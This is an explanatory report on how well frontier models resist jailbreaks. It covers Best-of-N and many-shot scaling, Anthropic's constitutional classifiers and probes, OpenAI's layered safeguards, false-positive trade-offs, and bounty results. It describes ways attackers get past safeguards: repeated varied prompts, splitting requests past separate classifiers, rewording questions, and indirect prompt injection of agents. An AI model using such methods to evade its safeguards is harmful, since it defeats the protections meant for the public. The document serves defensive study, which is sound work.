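Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with only 0.6% of these requests when the researchers asked once and plainly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. As with the models of 2023, a very low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use poorly predicted what an attacker could obtain. Circuit breakers helped, since a similar Llama model without them failed on 94% of the requests.

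Many of the successes came within the first 100 attempts. That number was enough for 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and half of them on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. With 500 attempts on three leading models, varying the request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeating it unchanged.

Hughes and colleagues found that the overall success rate, written ASR, roughly followed another power law:

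−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

N is again the number of attempts, a sets the model's initial resistance, and b sets how quickly that resistance falls with more attempts. Many models had similar values of b, but a varied widely. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though it tended to underestimate success against the most vulnerable models.

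The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. At that value, if a safeguard doubled a, an attacker would need about twelve times as many attempts for the same success rate. The extra attempts would be a minor expense unless the attacker kept losing accounts, in which case they would be a serious obstacle. If the curve continued, a million attempts would succeed on about 93% of the requests.

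The power-law trend may not continue. If every request had the same chance of success, the 41% after 100 attempts would have become more than 99% after 1,000, so the slower rise must come largely from some requests being much harder than others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which re-examined this type of attack, found that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. Averaging over requests of unequal difficulty can produce a curve that looks like one. The formula can therefore reasonably predict results somewhat beyond the data, but it can't establish that every request will eventually succeed. Hughes and colleagues also thought the attack needed testing with many more attempts.

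Whether Best-of-N counts as a universal jailbreak depends on whether the prompt or only the procedure has to be reusable. The procedure works on most requests, but each request needs its own search, and when the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. They also counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. Someone with a long project and no expertise would have to repeat the search for every question and then judge whether each answer was any good. Combining Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking shortens the search, cutting the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

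### What has changed on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of either study's main measurements on the frontier models of late 2026. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the many-shot power law in 2025, but on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. It is therefore unknown whether hundreds of examples, or 10,000 varied attempts, would still work on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

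*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. A set of six static techniques, one of which used a few examples in the prompt, succeeded 80 times in nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Even if the technique with examples accounted for all 80 successes on Opus 4.8, it would have worked on only about 1% of requests. The short form of the attack therefore rarely works against these two models. A higher starting point would produce this result, but the result is not evidence about the slope.

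Adaptive attacks succeeded more often. A search in which another AI model rewrote the request after seeing the response succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Around half of the successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, and the gain from continuing had fallen sharply by the third. Franco concludes that extra iterations help an attacker little. But this search stopped after three steps, and Best-of-N's success rate was still climbing after thousands of attempts, so the finding may not hold for much longer searches. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that companies add to their products.

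There is less evidence on long conversations. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five conversations with each of three models, using an attacking model that could adapt over several turns. The attacker broke Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. Three of the four successes came in the first round, so conversation length contributed little. However, fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models or detect a modest effect of length. In its own multi-turn tests, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 about as safe as Mythos 5.

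A longer context doesn't always favour the attacker. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added irrelevant text to the prompts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably. One model's refusal rate rose as the text grew, reaching nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Many of the agents also became worse at their tasks, and one agent's performance on both harmless and harmful tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. An attacker who uses a very long prompt may therefore get less competent help, although this could change as models get better at using long contexts.

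Defenders can also spend more computing power. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. This made the models more resistant to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack's success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, so this is some of the better evidence that a general ability can also make models more resistant. They also found important exceptions, including attacks on the reasoning itself.

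OpenAI now accounts for repeated attempts when it tests a model without its production safeguards. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes a multi-turn test with a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better on this measure than earlier models.

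## How do classifier-based defences work, and what do they cost?

A company can build and update a safety classifier without retraining the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic valued this flexibility. In early experiments, they had trained a model to refuse the attacks that testers found, but that training did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

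### From written rules to a classifier

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on data generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. (This is separate from the constitution that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.) The rules for chemical weapons list forbidden subjects, such as producing restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as household products, school chemistry and cooking. The permitted list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, because this classifier was meant only to block help with chemical weapons.

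The researchers then turn the rules into training examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests on each subject and answers to them, and a second model filters out any refusals. Software makes many versions of each example by translating it, rewording it or putting it in the form of a known jailbreak. The researchers also add ordinary, harmless conversations. A company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without collecting real conversations about weapons.

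Including examples of the permitted subjects improved robustness by more than 40%, even though harmless examples contain no attacks. The researchers limited each classifier's false positives, so a classifier that is better at recognising harmless chemistry can block more of everything else without exceeding that limit.

The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt and labels it harmful or not harmful. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the protected model, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier, which checks only the answer.

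The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers trained it to minimise this quantity:

Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ) + λ·L

Here pₜ is the estimate after token t, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L measures the classifier's error in predicting the next token of the text, and λ sets the weight of that error. Including L helps the classifier retain its general language ability.

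In use, a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer, even if later text would have shown it to be harmless. To make training more like real use, the researchers gradually replaced each pₜ in the formula with the highest estimate so far.

### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons by combining published jailbreaks, new ones from internal testing and text transformations. They discarded any attack that failed even on a model without refusal training. The main test used 5,681 attacks whose techniques did not appear in the classifiers' training data, including some designed to get around classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer,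 including at least two harmful ones.

In this test, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%. No single technique worked on all ten questions. The researchers had already removed attacks that didn't work on an unrestricted model, so the 86% is not the success rate of a typical jailbreak. The attacks were also static, so the 4.4% is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the classifiers.

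An output classifier can also stop a harmful answer too late. In a separate check of 10,000 attacks, the researchers cut off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the user would already have seen harmful information.

Another comparison measured how much each layer contributed, on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this only to about 14%, but adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The separately built layers accounted for most of the reduction, which fits the persistent lag view of where resistance comes from. The result doesn't support that view's other claim,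 that attackers will keep finding ways past such layers.

In another experiment relevant to the convergence view, the researchers trained some classifiers from a raw language model and others from a version that Anthropic had already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The classifiers that started from the raw model performed better, probably because the other version had already learned a broader concept of harm that conflicted with the narrow rules about chemical weapons.

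### What the first version cost

The classifiers blocked few ordinary conversations, but they blocked many more harmless questions about advanced chemistry.

| Harmless material | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from chatbot users | 3.4% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 1.5% |
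| Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26% |

The first figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. A chemist would have been refused much more often than this average suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistaken refusals at the same level of robustness, so they attributed the problem to the classifiers' limited ability rather than to the method.

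The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by an estimated 23.7%. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. The input classifier must also process the whole input, which takes a lot of compute even for a small model.

### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

In the first version, one classifier checked only the input and the other only the output. An attacker could get past them by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or by getting the model to disguise its answer. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. This makes a disguised answer easier to recognise, because the request shows how it was disguised.

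The researchers let their existing input classifier continue reading as the model wrote its answer, which required no new training method. Human red teamers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but computing costs rose by 50% because a larger classifier now had to read the output.

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the stronger one. It reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which makes the final decision. Because a false alarm at the first stage doesn't disrupt the user, the first classifier can be weaker and flag more exchanges.

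Suppose that running the strong classifier on all traffic takes 100 units of compute. A first-stage classifier a third of the size takes about 33, and running the strong one on the 10% of traffic that the first stage passes on takes another 10, for a total of 43. The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but the two stages account for only part of that reduction. Updated models and better engineering had already cut the strong classifier's compute to a third.

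The last change was to replace the first-stage classifier with a probe. A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations, the numbers in its internal representations, by a learned weight and adds up the results to score harmfulness. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

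Training a probe to judge an answer before it is complete presents a difficulty. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent paragraph. If a training method punishes every wrong estimate equally, and both endings are equally common, it will push the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers solved this by weighting each token's error like this:

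wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's harmfulness score at token t, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. The sum in the denominator runs over all the scored positions in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the positions with the highest scores. The innocent opening has a low score and so gets little weight, which keeps the penalty for rating it harmless small. A high score in a harmless answer gets a heavy penalty, because in use it would cut the answer off.

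On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe did almost as well as a full classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked much better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and decides those cases by combining the two scores with nearly equal weights.

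Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to evade, since attackers can change what a model writes more easily than they can control its activations. This is plausible when the attackers are users of a commercial model, who cannot see its activations. But the comparison between the probe and the classifiers used a fixed set of old attacks, none of which were designed to evade a probe.

Probes also don't fit neatly into either the convergence or the persistent lag view. The company adds them separately, but they rely on how the protected model itself represents a harmful request. If more capable models represent such requests more clearly, probes could improve along with them. That improvement would come from greater understanding and not necessarily from better values, since a probe could work even on a model that was willing to help.

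### Lower costs and fewer false positives

The table compares the four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with the computing cost of the first set at 100.

| Design | Added computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

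The final design uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs, and adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. It also did best in human red teaming.

The new system has a modestly lower false positive rate than the first design. It refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the researchers' own version of the first design, which they ran for the new paper. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the new system with the 0.38% from 2025, which came from classifiers with different rules and a different threshold. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, whose large and clear gain is in computing cost.

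The 0.05% figure also comes from a trial in which the classifiers ran on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. It includes any real attacks the classifiers caught, although those were probably a small part of the total.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI independently arrived at a two-stage design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the two companies' methods and describes OpenAI's 2025 biology safeguards. A fast classifier first checked whether content was about biology, and if it was, a model that needed more compute checked it for danger. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic is easier to recognise, but screening by topic also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework questions, to the second stage.

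OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the version from July 2026, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The second stage is a "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the content with a detailed list of threats and blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category. The two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal signals much as Anthropic's probes do. If they detect that a harmful answer may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen for a separate check, after which the answer either continues or stops for good. A pause inconveniences an honest user much less than a refusal, so OpenAI can tolerate more false alarms at this point.

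The company tested the whole system on deliberately difficult cases and reported recall, the share of harmful cases that the system flagged.

| What the system checked | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| The answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Both together | 94.8% | 80.6% |

In biology, checking the answer alone misses 10.3% of cases, and checking the prompt as well halves this to 5.2%. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well only lowers the share missed from 20.2% to 19.4%. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, only about 5% of cybersecurity cases would get past both. They evidently miss mostly the same cases, and safeguards with shared weaknesses protect much less than the same number of independent ones. The two subjects had different test sets, so the table doesn't prove that biology is easier to monitor.

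OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by training the model and its monitors separately. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of safe responses from the model itself rose from 92.8% to 98.1% on cyber prompts taken from real use. On the most severe biology prompts it fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, although Sol was also much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. In biology, at least, OpenAI was strengthening the outer layers while the model's own resistance stayed about the same or fell slightly.

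### The threshold and the safety margin

Recall doesn't measure how many harmless requests a system blocks. A classifier gives each request a score, and the company chooses the score above which to block. Lowering that threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues used in their bounty programme was extremely strict and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version under the same rules refused only about 1.74%, so part of the prototype's strictness came from poor discrimination between harmful and harmless requests and was not necessary for safety.

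Anthropic deliberately made its classifiers somewhat stricter again with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. Anthropic calls this extra strictness a "safety margin", and it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

The margin also provides some protection when a jailbreak works. An attack that shifts the classifier's judgement slightly may unlock only requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless. The attacker needs a larger shift to unlock the dangerous ones. This protection is limited, since a universal jailbreak would by definition unlock the dangerous requests too.

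When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system usually passes it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, rather than refusing. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions across all the subjects the classifiers covered, including cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. The share may have changed later that month, when Anthropic retrained the cyber classifier in a way that made it block more harmless coding requests.

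The average again hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting blocked questions as failures lowered the score to 55.56%, which implies that the safeguards blocked roughly 40% of them. On a separate set of tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks that went to Opus 4.8. A user whose request goes to the weaker model therefore loses some quality but still gets a useful service.

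More detailed rules can reduce the number of harmless requests a classifier blocks. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, because Anthropic wanted to release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, had experts review them, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

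### Why a small error rate still affects many people

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% can block far more harmless requests than attacks. A hypothetical service might receive ten million requests a day, of which 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. If its classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, it will block 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests each day.

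| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999,900 | about 5,000 |

For every attack it stops, the service blocks about 53 harmless requests. Only 1.9% of the blocked requests are attacks, even though the classifier is right about 99.95% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones. In general, if a share b of all requests are attacks, and the classifier catches a share r of attacks and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests, the share of blocked requests that are attacks is

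r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is very small, this share is close to r·b/f, so it depends heavily on f. At the 2025 system's 0.38% rate, the service would block about 38,000 harmless requests a day, or 400 for each attack.

Now suppose the company lowers the threshold to catch 99 attacks instead of 95, and the false-positive rate doubles to 0.1%. The classifier then blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests, or 1,250 for each extra attack it stops. This could still be worthwhile if any of those four attacks might lead to mass deaths, but not if the attackers wanted information they could easily find elsewhere. The right threshold therefore depends on what the model could add to an attacker's abilities, which explains why Anthropic was stricter with its most capable model.

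The same arithmetic shows why a second stage is so useful. If a probe flags 5.5% of the ten million requests, it sends 550,000 to the second classifier, almost all of them harmless. Refusing them all would make the service very unpopular. If the second classifier clears about 99% of them, the service refuses only around 5,000.

It also means that a single blocked request is poor grounds for closing someone's account. Several blocked requests are better evidence, because a persistent attacker will trigger the classifier repeatedly, while most honest users rarely will. But a virologist may trigger it every day through legitimate work. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain levels of risk and can respond with measures short of a ban, such as stricter blocking or an invitation to apply for special access.

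### Why cybersecurity is harder to fence off than biology

Useful research in biology can overlap with dangerous work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research into toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers can use this overlap to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

A company can block requests about a large part of biology without ruining its product for most customers, because few people need help with virology and a classifier can usually recognise the subject from the text. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, which frustrated biologists but left most sessions unaffected.

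Cybersecurity has no such border between legitimate and harmful requests. Programming is one of the main uses of these models, and programmers constantly look for errors in their code, some of which are security flaws. Finding a flaw lets a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their systems and reveal weak points, so even the later steps of an attack can be legitimate work.

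Anthropic divides cyber requests for Fable 5 into four groups, with different treatment for each.

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
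| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some false positives |

For the second group, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. That information usually isn't in the text, and a user can lie about it, so a more accurate classifier would not solve the problem.

The line between the second and third groups also moves as other models improve. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. When those other models can find more flaws, Fable 5 should be allowed to find them too, so the classifier needs new rules even if neither Fable 5 nor its users have changed.

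Cyberattacks by AI agents can also stretch over hundreds of steps, many of them harmless in isolation. Fable 5's cyber safeguard uses the same combination of a probe and a classifier as Constitutional Classifiers++, with training data weighted towards long tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the safeguard flagged 407 of 410 attempts at an exploit-writing test, after an average of 27 turns. However, the test measured the model's hacking ability, and nobody was trying to get past the safeguard. An attacker might also get something useful from the steps before the flag.

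Both companies have responded by giving some users more access than others. OpenAI lets verified security professionals use its models for more sensitive work and has a similar programme for biology research organisations, though it still blocks the most dangerous requests for everyone. Anthropic offers selected partners Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. These programmes give the companies the missing context about who is asking, but they make a verified account valuable to an attacker, who might find it easier to steal one than to jailbreak the public model.

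## What have bounty programmes and public challenges found?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered outsiders money to look for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has published most of its results, including the times its safeguards failed. OpenAI has published the rules of its programmes but apparently not what the testers found.

### Anthropic's first two tests

Anthropic ran its first large test in 2024, on the prototype classifiers that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from 800 applications through the bounty platform HackerOne. They counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 prompts and had at least three blocked. Over two months, the testers looked for one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well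 as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

The testers sent in 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and no tester got answers to more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work.

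Even the better scores probably overstate what the testers obtained. The most successful testers mostly reworded the questions until they looked harmless, or got the model to write very long answers that scored points for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these testers had exploited weaknesses in the grading more than they had defeated the classifiers.

One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions, but it depended on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

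In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week, protected by classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants had to get through eight questions, and an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. (Exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count may leave out anyone who failed there.)

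Four participants got the model to answer all eight questions, all in the last two days of the seven-day contest. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It judged another to be borderline because its finder had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question. The other two didn't meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

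The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker has no grader and could only check the model's instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

### Four bounties on improved classifiers

Anthropic kept running bounties as it redesigned the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the results for four designs. Testers again had eight questions and needed answers with half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. The table also counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five questions answered.

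| Design | Testers' prompts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The people who found the four complete attacks on the oldest design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only complete attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

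High-risk vulnerabilities per prompt fell by 73% from the first design to the last. Testers found so few that some of this drop could be luck. If the two designs were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about 15% of the time. Combining the three newer designs gives stronger evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 prompts against those designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the oldest, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that having a classifier read the answer together with the request helped, but much weaker evidence that the final design is harder to break than the two before it.

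The comparison is imperfect because the bounties used different Claude models. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions for the last two designs, gave testers the old questions with their scoring guides, and shifted more of the reward money to attacks that got answers to every question.

No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

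### The thousand hours on Fable 5's safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reported that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing had yielded no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's system card confirms this but adds that the testers spent those hours on a different model.

Anthropic and Gray Swan ran two contests. In the public one, people attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak. They did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but both tasks were simpler ones that also have legitimate uses. In the private contest, vetted testers attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. The private contest was so hard that Anthropic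 continued it as hourly paid work, partly to keep the testers interested. The system card does not give the prizes or the number of participants for either contest.

Opus 4.8 was a sensible model to use for testing the safeguards, although it needed its own probe. But the 1,000 hours of testing provide almost no evidence about whether Fable 5 itself is better aligned than earlier models.

The task had also changed since the earlier bounties, from asking questions about weapons to getting an AI agent to carry out cyberattack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or writing ransomware. Testers worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and could write their own system prompt and call on other models, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. They had no direct programming access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. When a classifier blocked them, they couldn't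 go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

Anthropic's own automated attacker, built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, could backtrack and had up to 400 turns per run. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. So the new safeguards made a large difference even against an attacker that could backtrack.

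Hired testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs found a technique that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite the Fable-style safeguards. It had developed the technique on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the one Anthropic released. It spent another five days using a published automated attack but found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful cyber requests to Fable 5, and none worked.

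0DIN, a separate bounty programme that collects jailbreaks for many companies' models, reported eleven that worked on Fable 5. These weren't necessarily universal, and 0DIN's collection differs from the 30 public jailbreaks, so both results can be right. Finding no universal jailbreak is a much narrower result than finding no jailbreaks at all.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next model, Fable 5.1.

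### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has announced three bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. The first covered ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

| Model | Testing period | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | From 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app | Until 27 July 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |

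OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt that would get all ten biology and chemistry questions answered from a new chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added that the attack must not trigger moderation. Both also offered $10,000 to the first team that got every question answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) still required a single prompt but cut the number of questions to five.

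In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme that also covers GPT-5.6, and doubled the prize for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome, the number of participants or the hours spent for any of the three programmes. It admits testers by application or invitation and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a winner couldn't announce the result either. The higher prize could equally mean that nobody had won or that OpenAI thought a jailbreak of a more capable model was worth more. The programmes may have helped OpenAI fix its safeguards, but they don't give anyone outside the company evidence of resistance.

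### Contests on AI agents

Gray Swan has run open competitions on a platform called the Arena since September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that people could jailbreak models from every company in the first contest. By his account, they jailbroke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but usually no more than about a day.

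The company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The contest was about indirect prompt injection of AI agents, in which attackers hide instructions in places such as web pages and forum posts.

This is a different problem from a universal jailbreak. The person using the agent is innocent, and the attacker may never talk to the model directly. One harmful action, such as sending a private file to a stranger, can be enough, so the attacker doesn't need a technique that works on most requests in a domain. Defending against it means working out whose instructions the agent should follow, and a classifier that recognises information about chemical weapons is little help with that. A model could do very well in this contest and still have a universal jailbreak for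 biology, or the reverse.

Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The best tester on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If skilled testers become scarcer, future contests may end without a winner more often, even if the models are no harder to break.

### What does a bounty without a winner show?

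Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is then

P(none) = e^(−λT)

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A test with no success therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate higher than about three per T hours. For a 1,000-hour test, that limit is one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. The Fable 5 result is therefore compatible with safeguards that one person working full time would break about every two months.

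Participants in the February 2025 demonstration found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the true rate were the same for Fable 5's safeguards, a 1,000-hour test would find none about 76% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to each Anthropic test that reported its hours and found no universal jailbreak.

| Test | Estimated hours | Highest rate it leaves possible | Chance of finding nothing at the demonstration's rate |
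|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, 2024 | 4,720 | One per 1,600 hours | 28% |
| Final design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 1,736 | One per 580 hours | 63% |
| Fable 5's safeguards, public contest | 1,000 | One per 330 hours | 76% |

The Fable 5 result alone therefore doesn't prove that the safeguards improved after 2025. If the old success rate still held, there would be a 48% chance of no successes across the two later tests combined. To rule out that rate at 95% confidence, Anthropic would have needed about 11,100 hours of testing without a success.

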